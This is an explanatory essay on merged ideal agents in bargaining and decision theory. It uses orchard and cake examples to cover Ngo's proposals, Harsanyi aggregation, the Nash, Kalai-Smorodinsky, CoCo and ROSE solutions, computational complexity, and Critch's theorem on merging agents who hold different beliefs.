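# Why ideal bargaining agents cannot be computed, and what might approximate them

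## What a merged ideal agent is, and what "intractable" means

A merged agent is a single decision-maker that several agents with different goals build to act for all of them. Company mergers and federations of states are close examples, although the original members usually keep some power to decide for themselves. In the idealized version used in decision theory and bargaining theory, the parties design the new agent from scratch, hand over everything they control, and can rely on it to act as designed. It is unclear what such an agent should aim for and whether anything could compute its choices.

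Two fruit growers show why anyone would want a merged agent. Ada cares only about apples and Ben only about plums. Ada's land can yield 2 crates of apples a year or 6 of plums, and Ben's can yield 6 of apples or 2 of plums. Farming alone, Ada gets 2 crates of apples and Ben gets 2 of plums. If each grew the crop that suits their land and they swapped harvests, each would have 6 crates of the fruit they want. But the plots lie far apart and plums ripen first, so Ada would send hers in August and learn only in October whether Ben had planted apples. If he had planted plums, he would end up with 8 crates and she would have none. They could remove this risk by jointly designing a manager who runs both plots and delivers both crops.

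Six crates each is the obvious instruction to give that manager, unless Ada owns more land than Ben, they disagree about the weather, or they bargain after the season has already turned out well for one of them.

### The basic terms

A *utility function* assigns a score to each outcome, and an agent that has one chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Ada's function gives one point per crate of apples and nothing for anything else. She would make the same choices at ten points per crate, so there is no natural exchange rate between her points and Ben's, and anyone who wants to add them has to choose one.

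A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has observed anything. Suppose one variety of apple tree yields 4 crates in any summer, while another yields 8 in a wet summer and 1 in a dry one. A grower who thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely expects 4.5 crates from the riskier variety and plants it. A grower who puts 60% on a dry summer expects 3.8 and plants the safe one. The two growers have the same utility function and choose differently only because their priors differ.

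A *policy* is a rule that says what to do after every possible series of observations. Suppose Ada looks out on two mornings, sees rain or sun, and decides each time whether to water. There are two possible series of observations before her first decision and four before her second. A policy specifies a choice for each of these six cases, so there are 2⁶ = 64 policies. With a third morning, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

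An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all Pareto-optimal combinations of utilities. With both plots under one manager, 6 crates of apples and 6 of plums is on the frontier. So is 8 crates of apples and no plums, since any plums for Ben would make Ada worse off and the definition doesn't require an arrangement to be fair.

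Separate farming, which gives each grower 2 crates, is well inside the frontier. It is also the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Ben will refuse any deal that leaves him with fewer than 2 crates, so the most Ada can get is 7⅓, with two thirds of her land turned over to apples. Along the frontier between that deal and its mirror image, one grower's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining theory offers rules for picking a point there, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point and here gives each grower 6 crates.

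A different orchard illustrates the last term. Its two plots are identical, and which fruit grows well depends on the year. In an apple year, each plot yields 5 crates of apples or 1 of plums; in a plum year, it yields 5 of plums or 1 of apples. The two kinds of year are equally likely. If Ada and Ben each always plant their own favourite, each gets 5 crates in a good year and 1 in a bad year, an average of 3. If both always plant the fruit that grows best that year, Ada gets 10 crates of apples in apple years and none in plum years, an average of 5, and Ben also averages 5.

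They can't get there with a deal struck after learning the year, because all of the gain comes from trading across years. In a plum year, the two plots together can produce 10 crates of plums, 2 of apples, or a mixture on the straight line between. Separate planting, which gives Ada 1 crate of apples and Ben 5 of plums, is already on that line.

An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. An *updateful* agent chooses each action using the probabilities it holds after its latest observation. If Ada is updateless and can count on Ben to reciprocate, she plants plums in a plum year and gets nothing in return that year. If she is updateful, she plants apples and takes her one crate, but if Ben had foreseen this, he would never have grown apples for her in the good years.

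### Ngo's five proposals

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, connected these notions in a short post on the forum LessWrong. He lists five ways idealised agents could merge, and each one after the first is meant to fix a flaw in the previous one.

1. The agents merge into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that they settle by bargaining. Ngo's objection is that this is not Pareto-optimal when the agents hold different beliefs. (Two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather can both expect to profit from a bet, and fixed weights leave no room for it.)
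2. The weights start from a bargain and then shift over time, according to how accurately each original agent predicted the future. The merged agent still misses the gains from *acausal trade*, an exchange of favours between agents who cannot interact and rely on reasoning about each other.
3. The agents bargain over the weights, but each must obey any commitment that a "logically earlier" version of itself would have made. This opens a *commitment race*, in which each party gains by binding itself, earlier and earlier, to accept only good deals.
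4. Each agent also obeys the commitments it would have made from behind a *veil of ignorance*, an imagined standpoint from which one chooses without knowing which agent one will be. From there nobody would want a destructive race. But an agent that has set aside its values, its beliefs and its place in the world seems to have nothing left from which to get a prior.
5. Behind the veil, the agents adopt a *Schelling prior*, one that many agents would pick independently because it stands out as the natural choice. Commitments are useful only if others believe them, so Ngo asks for a prior that is plainly not cherry-picked and that a wide range of agents can reason about easily.

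Ngo's example of acausal trade is like the orchard example, but with separate universes in place of good and bad years. An agent that wants only paperclips is in a universe where paperclips are hard to make and staples are easy. It would like to give resources to agents that want staples, in exchange for their making more paperclips in universes where paperclips are easy. Ada and Ben could have met during the winter, before either knew what sort of year was coming, but the paperclip and staple agents never had such a period. This is why Ngo uses the odd phrase "logically earlier". Each agent is bound by the promise that a version of it would have made before working out where it stood, whether or not that version ever existed. In a separate essay, *Coalitional agency* (online by August 2024), he grants that such hypothetical past selves complicate the picture.

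That essay also gives a reason for updatelessness that does not depend on trade between universes, which is that an agent using a decision theory should never want to replace it. Updateful Ada's theory fails this test. In the winter, before she knows what kind of year it will be, she would choose to become someone who plants plums in plum years, provided that Ben could see the change and respond to it.

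The race in the third proposal is easy to reproduce in the first orchard, where the land varies but every year is the same. Ada vows in January to reject anything under 7 crates. If Ben hears of it in time, his best reply is to accept 3, which still beats the 2 he would get alone. But if he had already made the same vow in December, and Ada did not hear of it before making hers, both vows hold and each gets only 2.

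Ngo says the fifth version describes *the* ideal agent, not just an ideal agent, but makes it "totally computationally intractable". He promised to describe some approximations in a later post. The date of the list is uncertain, and no known later piece by Ngo is labelled as the promised sequel. *Coalitional agency* is the closest in subject. In it, he asks whether a coalition of an agent's own parts might approximate bargaining solutions or updateless choice, and leaves the question for further research.

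The remark about intractability has no proof behind it. Ngo calls the list messy and haphazard, and it lacks the measure of problem size and the exact definition of a solution that any formal result of this kind needs. The five versions also differ in how much computation they require. Ada and Ben can work out the first quickly by hand. For the fifth, they must settle on a prior by considering what a vast range of possible agents would find natural, and it is hard even to say what the input to that calculation would be.

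### Grades of difficulty

Ngo's agent is ideal on the assumption that thinking takes no time or other resources, and a different assumption gives a different ideal. The web page *Ideal agent* lists candidates including the ideal computable agent, the ideal polynomial-time agent, and the agent that does best according to a simplified model of the world, and concludes that no single ideal agent exists. This seems right, so the choice of limit on thinking matters a good deal. Computer scientists have a standard vocabulary for such limits, in which a "problem" is a whole family of cases of every size, such as all possible delivery rounds, and its difficulty is how fast the work grows as the cases get larger.

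| Term | Meaning | Everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the case | Putting a list of names in alphabetical order |
| NP-hard | A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are checkable in polynomial time | Planning the shortest delivery round through a list of addresses |
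| PSPACE-complete | The problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and is as hard as any problem of which that is true | Working out whether the player to move can force a win at Reversi, on a board of any size |
| NEXP-complete | Solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and the problem is as hard as any of that kind | Writing rule books in advance for two rescuers who will search without a radio, so that together they reach a given chance of success |
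| Undecidable | No program gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case, however long it runs | Telling whether a frozen computer program will ever finish |
| Approximation within a factor | A method guarantees a result no worse than a fixed multiple of the best one | Finding a delivery round at most twice as long as the shortest |

"Intractable" describes every problem in the table that can be solved in principle, but only with resources that grow unreasonably fast with the size of the case. "Uncomputable" is broader than "undecidable" because it also covers tasks whose answer isn't yes or no.

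For a case of size n, a polynomial method might take n² steps and an exponential one 2ⁿ. At size 60, the polynomial method takes 3,600 steps. The exponential method takes about a billion billion, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. At size 80, the polynomial method takes 6,400 steps, and the exponential method would run for about 38 million years.

The evidence that the problems in the table are intractable is stronger for some classes than for others. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time method, and this would hold even if the others turned out to have one. The rescuers' problem gives some sense of why NEXP-complete problems are so hard. Each rule book has to cover every series of observations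 its reader might make, and the number of those series multiplies with each step, as it did with Ada's mornings. Neither rescuer knows what the other has seen, so one can't write either book without considering the whole of the other.

Some problems that are intractable to solve exactly can still be approximated efficiently. For the delivery round, a planner can find in polynomial time the set of roads with the smallest total length that links all the addresses, then send the driver along each road once in each direction. This route is at most twice as long as the shortest possible round, because removing one leg from the shortest round leaves a set of roads that also links all the addresses, and that set can't be shorter than the one the planner found. Other problems are hard even to approximate. For example, finding a large group of party guests who all know one another is NP-hard even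 if the group only has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest such group, however small that fraction is.

Another problem is that a utility function has no natural zero, so "at least half of the best score" has no fixed meaning. Adding 100 points to every outcome doesn't change Ada's choices, but her worst deal, getting no apples, now scores over 90% of her best. Measuring gains from the disagreement point avoids this problem, which is another reason to keep track of that point.

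All of these hardness results concern the worst case. Because the delivery problem is NP-hard, it is generally believed that every exact method is slow on some lists of addresses, but those lists may be rare or contrived. Specialists have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. Even an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints one line and stops will stop. Some mergers are clearly easy too, such as Ada and Ben's, and a hardness theorem about merged agents would not establish whether the mergers people care about are hard.

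## Weighted sums of utilities and the bargain that sets the weights

Ngo's first proposal combines the older ideas that a merged agent should maximise a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities and that the agents should settle the weights by bargaining. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard argument for using a weighted sum in 1955. Theorists have several rival rules for the bargain, and under most of them nobody knows the weights until the bargain is over.

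### Why a weighted sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each party ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
- The merged agent does so too, using the same probabilities as the parties.
- If every party thinks one option is at least as good as another, the merged agent agrees.

The merged agent's utility function therefore has the form U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where c is a constant and none of the weights is negative.

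The third premise makes the merged agent indifferent whenever all the parties are, so its score for an option can depend only on their scores. If a fair coin decides between two options, each party's expected score is halfway between its scores for the two, and the merged agent's expected score must be halfway between its own two scores. A biased coin likewise puts every expected score the same fraction of the way from one option's score to the other's. The only rules that always preserve these proportions are weighted sums plus a constant. A negative weight would make the merged agent turn down something that helps one party and hurts nobody, which the third premise forbids. The premise does allow a weight of zero, so the theorem permits a merged agent that ignores Ben.

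The coin step fails if Ada thinks the coin is fair but Ben thinks it nearly always lands heads, which is why Ngo's second proposal lets the weights shift.

The same conclusion follows from the Pareto frontier. On a graph with Ada's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, the merged agent can reach every point on the straight line between any two points it can reach, because it can randomise between them. The attainable set is therefore *convex*. Through any point on the frontier of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of this line gives a rate of exchange between Ada's utility and Ben's. With weights in that ratio, no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than that frontier point. So if the parties share their beliefs, any merged agent on the frontier behaves as though it were maximising a weighted sum,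 whatever procedure its designers used.

### Corners and flat stretches

In the first orchard, the frontier is two straight lines that meet at a corner, at 6 crates of each fruit. On one line, a crate of apples trades for 3 of plums, and on the other, a crate of plums trades for 3 of apples. A manager with any ratio of weights between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 chooses the corner, so it makes no difference to the harvest whether Ada and Ben set her weight at 1 or 2.

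Flat stretches cause the opposite problem. Suppose Ada drives the hardest bargain she can and gets 7⅓ crates to Ben's 2. Only weights of 3 to 1 are consistent with this deal. But at those weights, every division on the same flat stretch as the deal scores 24, including the one that gives Ben nothing, so the manager can't tell from the weights alone which division was agreed.

Ada and Ben can fix this by writing the division of land into the deal. If the land were indivisible, they could toss a biased coin before building the manager. With probability two thirds, they give it weights slightly above 3 to 1, and it grows only apples (8 crates for Ada, none for Ben). Otherwise they give it weights slightly below 3 to 1, and each gets 6 crates. Ada then expects 7⅓ crates and Ben expects 2, as agreed. Either way, the manager maximises an ordinary weighted sum, and the coin toss is part of the bargain.

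### Rules for the bargain

In 1950, John Nash asked what a reasonable bargaining rule would look like. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, sets out the problem in its modern form. There is a convex set of attainable utilities and a disagreement point, and at least one attainable combination gives everyone more than the disagreement point does. The rule must satisfy four axioms:

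1. **Pareto optimality.** The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
2. **Invariance to scale.** Moving the zero of a party's utility function, or changing its unit, leaves the outcome the same.
3. **Symmetry.** Renumbering the parties makes no difference.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear, but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stands.

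Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four, which is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

For an example with a curved frontier, suppose Ada and Ben share a greenhouse where each extra unit for Ada takes more from Ben than the last did. If she gets a, the most he can get is b = 10 − a²/10. With no deal, both get 0. The product of their gains is a(10 − a²/10) = 10a − a³/10, which peaks where 10 − 3a²/10 = 0. This gives a ≈ 5.77 and b ≈ 6.67.

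At that point the frontier's slope is −a/5, or about −1.15, so giving Ada slightly more utility takes about 1.15 times as much from Ben. A merged agent that gave Ada's utility a weight of about 1.15 and Ben's a weight of 1 would therefore choose this point, but Ada and Ben could only find those weights by solving the bargain first. In general, the Nash solution gives each party a weight inversely proportional to its gain, which the bargain is supposed to determine.

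Weights can be picked in advance, but the result then depends on the arbitrary units of each agent's utility function. Equal weights give Ada 5 and Ben 7.5. If Ada multiplies her utility function by ten, equal weights give her everything, while the Nash solution selects the same outcome as before.

The fourth axiom is the most controversial. Suppose a new regulation bars Ada from receiving more than 6 units. The Nash solution does not change, because she was only getting 5.77. Critics find this baffling, since the options she lost were her bargaining chips. She could have offered to drop her extreme demands if Ben dropped his. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* takes such chips into account by finding the most each party could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, then giving each party the same fraction of its own maximum. In the greenhouse both maxima are 10, so each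 party gets 6.18. After the regulation, Ada's maximum is 6, and her share falls to 4.68 while Ben's rises to 7.81. This rule satisfies monotonicity instead of Nash's fourth axiom. Monotonicity means that if the options improve for one party and the other's maximum stays the same, the first party never ends up with less. Nash's defenders reply that their axiom makes a bargain less sensitive to how someone drew up the list of options, which seems an advantage when the list is long and the parties could pad it.

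Ehud Kalai also studied bargaining without the symmetry axiom. The solution then maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to an exponent that Vazirani calls the party's "clout". Doubling Ada's clout has the same effect as sending two copies of her to the negotiation. Clout is one way to account for a partner owning more land, but someone still has to decide how much clout an acre should give.

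| Rule | Ada | Ben | Ada's weight, if Ben's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed in advance | 5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Nash | 5.77 | 6.67 | 1.15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.18 | 6.18 | 1.24 |
| Nash, with Ada's clout doubled | 7.07 | 5 | 1.41 |

All four results are Pareto-optimal, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### Whether the merged agent should maximise expected utility

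Ngo also objects to his first proposal on grounds that apply even when the parties share all their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can give Alice all the cake because her weight is higher, give Bob all of it because his is, or weigh them equally and not care who gets it, in which case even a tiny incentive could decide who gets the whole cake. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser can never rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that a weighted sum cannot respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately once they have merged. They might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but the weighted sum has no term for fairness.

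Commenters made two main replies. The first is that an agent whose utility is proportional to cake has no objection to all-or-nothing deals. It would give up half a cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than a whole one. In the second orchard, for example, a manager with equal weights grows whichever fruit suits the year, and both growers do better on average. The indifference that looked like a weakness lets the manager put the land to its best use. The second reply is that a weighted sum splits the cake anyway if utility has diminishing returns or each extra slice takes more resources to provide.

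The second reply is that the parties would be foolish to accept a merger that falls short of the Pareto frontier, and that every merger on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss beforehand if the frontier is flat. Ngo responds that only some mergers can be built out of the existing agents. This objection concerns trust and does not dispute the theorem.

The cake example fails as a criticism of idealised merging. Ngo largely granted the first reply, but said the approach stops working once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The second orchard supports his point. If the climate changes and plum years stop, an equal-weight manager gives Ben nothing from then on, and no term in its utility function would lead it to compensate him.

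The mathematician Scott Garrabrant goes further and rejects one of the axioms behind expected utility. The *independence axiom* says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery with some chance of A and otherwise C to the same lottery with B in place of A. His counterexample is a married couple deciding where to move. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to take the job if it comes. Because Bob will then probably get something he loves, they also agree to move to Atlanta if it doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Atlanta and Boston, which violates the axiom.

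Garrabrant calls such a couple *geometrically rational*. They rank prospects by a weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. This amounts to maximising a product, as in Nash's solution with a disagreement point of zero. To see how the reversal happens, suppose Alice gives Atlanta 7 and the other two places 4, while Bob gives Atlanta 1, Boston 6 and California 10.

| Choice | Alice's expected score | Bob's expected score | Product | Sum |
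|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9.2 | 36.8 | 13.2 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 4.6 | 8.2 | 37.7 | 12.8 |

The product favours Boston in the first pair and Atlanta in the second. The unweighted sum favours Boston in both.

The usual argument for independence is that anyone who violates it will lose money. Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they now prefer Boston, they pay a penny to undo their own plan. Garrabrant answers that they don't switch. The couple is updateless, so Bob accepts Atlanta as the downside of a plan that was very good for him.

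Harsanyi's weighted sum can account for part of this. If the couple chooses a complete plan in advance, an expected-utility maximiser that gives Alice's scores 1.78 times the weight of Bob's would choose the same plan, and would still pick Atlanta after the job fell through. For a choice the plan didn't cover, the maximiser would apply the same weights, whereas Garrabrant's couple would ask what they would have agreed to if they had considered it at the start. The couple's approach seems fairer, but it requires them to work out a bargain they never made.

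### Threats

All the rules so far take the disagreement point as given. In many conflicts there is no obvious one, because what each side gets without a deal depends on how they would treat each other. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's *CoCo value* (short for cooperation and competition) handles this for two parties who can pay each other and whose utilities are both measured in money. It uses the identity A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2, where A and B are the parties' payoffs. The first term is a game in which the parties' interests coincide, and the second is a game in which they are exactly opposed. Each party receives half the largest total they could earn together, plus or minus half the payoff gap that would result if each did its best to come out ahead of the other.

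Two hot-dog sellers, Alice and Bob, are each choosing between the beach and the airport. Alice would make $200 alone at the beach or $100 alone at the airport. Bob would make half as much at either, and each seller's earnings halve if they choose the same place. They earn the most together, $250, if Alice goes to the beach and Bob to the airport. If they fought, both would go to the beach, and Alice would make $50 more than Bob. So Alice should end up with ($250 + $50)/2 = $150 and Bob with $100, which means she pays him $50 to go to the airport.

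Suppose Bob acquires a sledgehammer and could do $200 of damage to Alice's cart at no cost to himself. The total they can earn together is the same, but in a fight Alice would now finish $150 behind Bob. Her CoCo value drops to $50 and his rises to $200, even though he never damages the cart. In general, a costless option to do someone $1,000 of harm is worth $500 to its owner, which gives everyone a reason to invent more harmful threats.

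The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies six reasonable-looking axioms, so avoiding this result means giving up one of them. The axiom responsible is that gaining an option never hurts you. It fails in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does very well, because any sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel gives that driver another option but leaves them worse off.

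Some commenters defended the CoCo value, arguing that it looks ugly because people already live under agreements that rule out such threats, and imagining the threats means imagining those agreements no longer hold. That may explain the distaste, but the CoCo value still gives agents an incentive to buy sledgehammers.

The *ROSE value* (for random-order surplus extraction) is meant to remove this incentive. In the calculation, one party moves first and pays the other just enough to cooperate, and the results are averaged over who goes first. If Alice takes the beach first, Bob can make $50 wherever he goes, so a payment of one cent will send him to the airport, and she keeps almost all of the $200 she makes at the beach. If Bob takes the beach first, Alice can make $100 wherever she goes. The most they can make together with Bob at the beach is $200, so Bob can claim $100. Alice then proposes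 that they swap places, which raises the total to $250, and she keeps the other $150. Averaging the two cases gives Alice $175 and Bob $75.

The sledgehammer makes no difference to these figures. If Bob goes first and vows to use it, the total and the amount Alice could make without a deal both fall by $200, so the gap between them, which is all Bob can claim, stays the same. The inventor of the ROSE value proved that it resists this kind of costless destruction in general, but says that some conditional threats still work against it. When the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE points, and then they have to bargain over which one to use.

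Without money, the CoCo value leads back to the Nash solution. The slope at any point on a smooth frontier gives an imaginary exchange rate between the parties' utilities, and one can check whether either party would owe the other anything at that rate. At the Nash solution in the greenhouse, Ada's 5.77 units are worth 1.15 of Ben's units each, or 6.67 in total, which is exactly what Ben has, so neither owes the other anything. At the equal-weights point, Ben would owe Ada 1.25. Harsanyi had found the same general solution in 1963 by a different method, in which the parties choose their threats knowing that a Nash bargain will follow.

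### What the bargain costs to compute

Two parties with a simple frontier can find the Nash solution easily. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its logarithms, so the task becomes a *convex program*, in which any point that can't be improved by a small step is the best point overall. Vazirani explains that if the attainable set is convex and one can quickly check whether a point satisfies each constraint, a standard method gets as close to the solution as desired in polynomial time. For two parties whose constraints are all linear, as in the first orchard, he shows that linear programming finds the solution exactly. With three parties, the solution may be irrational and so impossible to write exactly in fractions.

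A convex set isn't much help without a short description. If the options are policies, there may be too many to list, as there were after only three of Ada's mornings.

Indivisible goods cause a different problem, which is that the division with the largest product of shares is NP-hard to find, even for two people. Suppose two heirs must divide a houseful of objects worth £100 in total, and they agree on the value of each object in whole pounds. The largest possible product of their shares is 2,500 if some division is exactly even, and at most 49 × 51 = 2,499 if none is. So any method that always finds the largest product can also tell whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is a known NP-hard problem. With two heirs, a polynomial-time method can still get as close to the largest product as desired. With many heirs whose tastes differ, and who value a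 collection at the sum of its parts, known methods come within a factor of about 1.45 of the best geometric mean of their shares. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than about 1.07 unless P = NP.

These guarantees assume that an heir who walks away gets nothing. If each heir could walk away with £49.50, only an exactly even division would benefit both. A method that guaranteed any approximation factor would have to find that division, so approximating would be as hard as solving the original problem.

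Lotteries remove the difficulty in this example. If the heirs care about expected value and accept lotteries for the furniture, a 30% chance of the piano is worth as much to them as a 30% share of it. The attainable set is then convex, so the quick methods work again. Harsanyi's premises already require the parties to judge lotteries by expected utility. So for an ideal merged agent, indivisible goods are a serious obstacle only when their values interact, for example when the piano is worth much more with its stool.

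Threats take more computation to analyse in larger groups. Computing the CoCo value for n parties means considering every way of splitting them into two opposing coalitions and working out who would win each fight. Twenty parties can split in 524,287 ways, and forty in about 550 billion. The ROSE value for n parties is an average over every order in which they could move, and twenty parties have 2.4 billion billion possible orders. One can estimate an average from a random sample, so these counts don't prove that the problem is intractable. But even a single fight between two coalitions of ten, in which each member has ten possible moves, involves ten billion joint moves on each side.

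Harsanyi saw that a large group might have several possible bargains, and he suggested another round of bargaining to choose between them. According to the inventor of the ROSE value, Harsanyi also thought that the frontier for a large group would be so hard to compute that a bargain might be stable simply because nobody could find a different one nearby. If so, some bargains will last only until one party gets better at computing the alternatives.

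## Merging agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have ordered a cake that will be either red or green, and Alice is 90% sure it will be red while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each has utility equal to the share of the cake they get. An even split gives each of them 0.5. Giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected utility of 0.9 by their own beliefs.

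A manager with fixed weights has no reason to carry out this deal. The colour it sees on opening the box doesn't affect how much Alice or Bob would enjoy the cake, so it does the same thing in both cases. The only exception is a manager with equal weights, which is indifferent between all divisions and might break the tie by colour. Andrew Critch (2017) ruled out this exception in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* by giving Alice and Bob diminishing returns. In his version, each scores 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for a whole one.

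| Alice's share of the total weight | What the manager does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| No fixed weights: they bet on the colour | Gives Alice the cake if it is red, Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

If Alice's weight is exactly one third, the manager is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, and could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice never gets more than half the cake this way, so she can't expect more than 20. If her weight is two thirds, the same limit applies to Bob. No fixed weights give both of them the 27 they expect from the bet.

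With these scores, they would bet only if they disagreed by a large amount. If each were 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would rather split the cake. If utility were proportional to cake, they would bet on any disagreement.

### Critch's theorem

Critch worked out what every Pareto-optimal policy must look like when the parties disagree. He describes each party's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything relevant. The world has hidden states, such as whether a blight has reached Ada's soil. Each action has some probability of moving the world from one state to another, and each state has some probability of producing each observation, such as spotted leaves. A utility function scores the whole series of states, and the process stops after a fixed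 number of steps. Two parties' POMDPs can differ in everything except the actions the merged agent can take, the observations it can make and the number of steps.

The theorem also assumes that the merged agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and that it can choose a policy at random before it starts. It further assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, have had the chance to learn from them, and still disagree.

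A policy is then Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after every possible history, the agent chooses an action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

P₁ is the probability that the first party's prior gave to the observations so far, given the actions the agent took. E₁ is the utility that the first party, after updating on those observations, would expect from the action if the agent followed its policy from then on. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. (If a starting weight is zero, the formula guarantees only that no alternative makes both parties better off.)

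The agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. It judges what is good for Alice by her own beliefs, even after she has predicted badly. If the cake is red, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1. More than twice Bob's weight is enough to get Alice the whole cake, and she now has nine times his weight. Any starting weights between 2:9 and 9:2 lead to the same bet, so Alice and Bob don't have to bargain over them very precisely.

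The shift in weight builds up over time. Suppose Ada thinks every summer has a 60% chance of being wet and Ben thinks it has a 40% chance. Each wet summer multiplies the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's by 1.5, and each dry one divides it by 1.5. If their weights start equal and seven of the first ten summers are wet, Ada's weight ends up about five times Ben's.

The proof has four steps:

1. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the set of attainable pairs of expected utilities is convex, even though each party calculates its expectation from its own beliefs. Every policy on the frontier therefore maximises w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, with both expectations taken before anything happens.
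2. Imagine a single agent whose situation depends on a coin toss it never sees. With probability w₁ (after scaling the weights to add up to 1), the world works as Alice believes and Alice's utility function is the one that counts. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and his utility function counts. A policy's expected score in this imaginary situation is exactly the weighted sum from step 1.
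3. A single agent with a perfect memory can plan one decision at a time. After any history, it chooses the action with the highest expected score given that history, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way. It can ignore histories that didn't happen.
4. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that the coin picked Alice's world is proportional to w₁ × P₁. These changing probabilities are the changing weights.

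If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weights in step 1 stay fixed even when the parties disagree. Fixed weights fail only if the agent applies them to the expectations the parties have after an observation.

Critch notes that the imaginary coin ties a question of fact to a question of value, which philosophers usually consider a mistake. Either the world works as Alice thinks and her goals are the right ones, or it works as Bob thinks and his are. Critch suggests that a person who works like this might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were in fact settling a bet between parts of themselves.

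Step 3 needs a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Critch warns that such a boundary is unrealistic if others can copy or simulate the agent, because its choice after one history may then affect what happens in other histories. He knew of no equivalent of step 3 for such cases.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that the same proof works for any number of parties. If something happens that a party thought impossible, that party's weight drops to zero and never recovers. If every party thought it impossible, all the weights are zero and the formula allows the agent to do anything.

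### Two runs on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell turned the theorem into a working program in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They built the imaginary single-agent problem from step 2 and gave it to an ordinary planning algorithm. They tested the program on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal square. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. Party 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of sliding the agent to a wrong neighbouring square.

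In the first run, the moves always worked. The agent set off towards goal 2. By the ninth frame it had seen eight moves in a row succeed, and it turned towards goal 1. Party 2 would have given that streak a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so Party 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to Party 2's. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move slipped. Party 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

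At each point along both routes, Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations using the losing party's model of the ice to estimate how that party would have seen its prospects. Party 1 became pessimistic as soon as the agent slipped. Party 2 stayed optimistic until the ninth frame, when its expected reward fell sharply. Under Party 2's model, the eight successful moves were luck, and a single slip would have given it complete control of the agent.

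These runs show that the program does what the theorem requires on one small grid, with beliefs chosen to produce a bet. The simulations are more revealing because they show that a party can lose control of the merged agent without ever thinking it was wrong. The researchers note that the party might then be tempted to stop cooperating.

### Whether the parties should accept the bets

It's strange to call the cake bet an improvement for both. It always gives one of them 30 and the other 0, while an even split gives them a total of 40. If we judge the bet by any single probability of red other than 0 or 1, some other arrangement is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. At 90%, for example, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, but giving Alice the whole cake with probability 70% and splitting it evenly otherwise would be worth 27 to her and 6 to him. Alice and Bob both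 like the bet, but for incompatible reasons, which economists call *spurious unanimity*.

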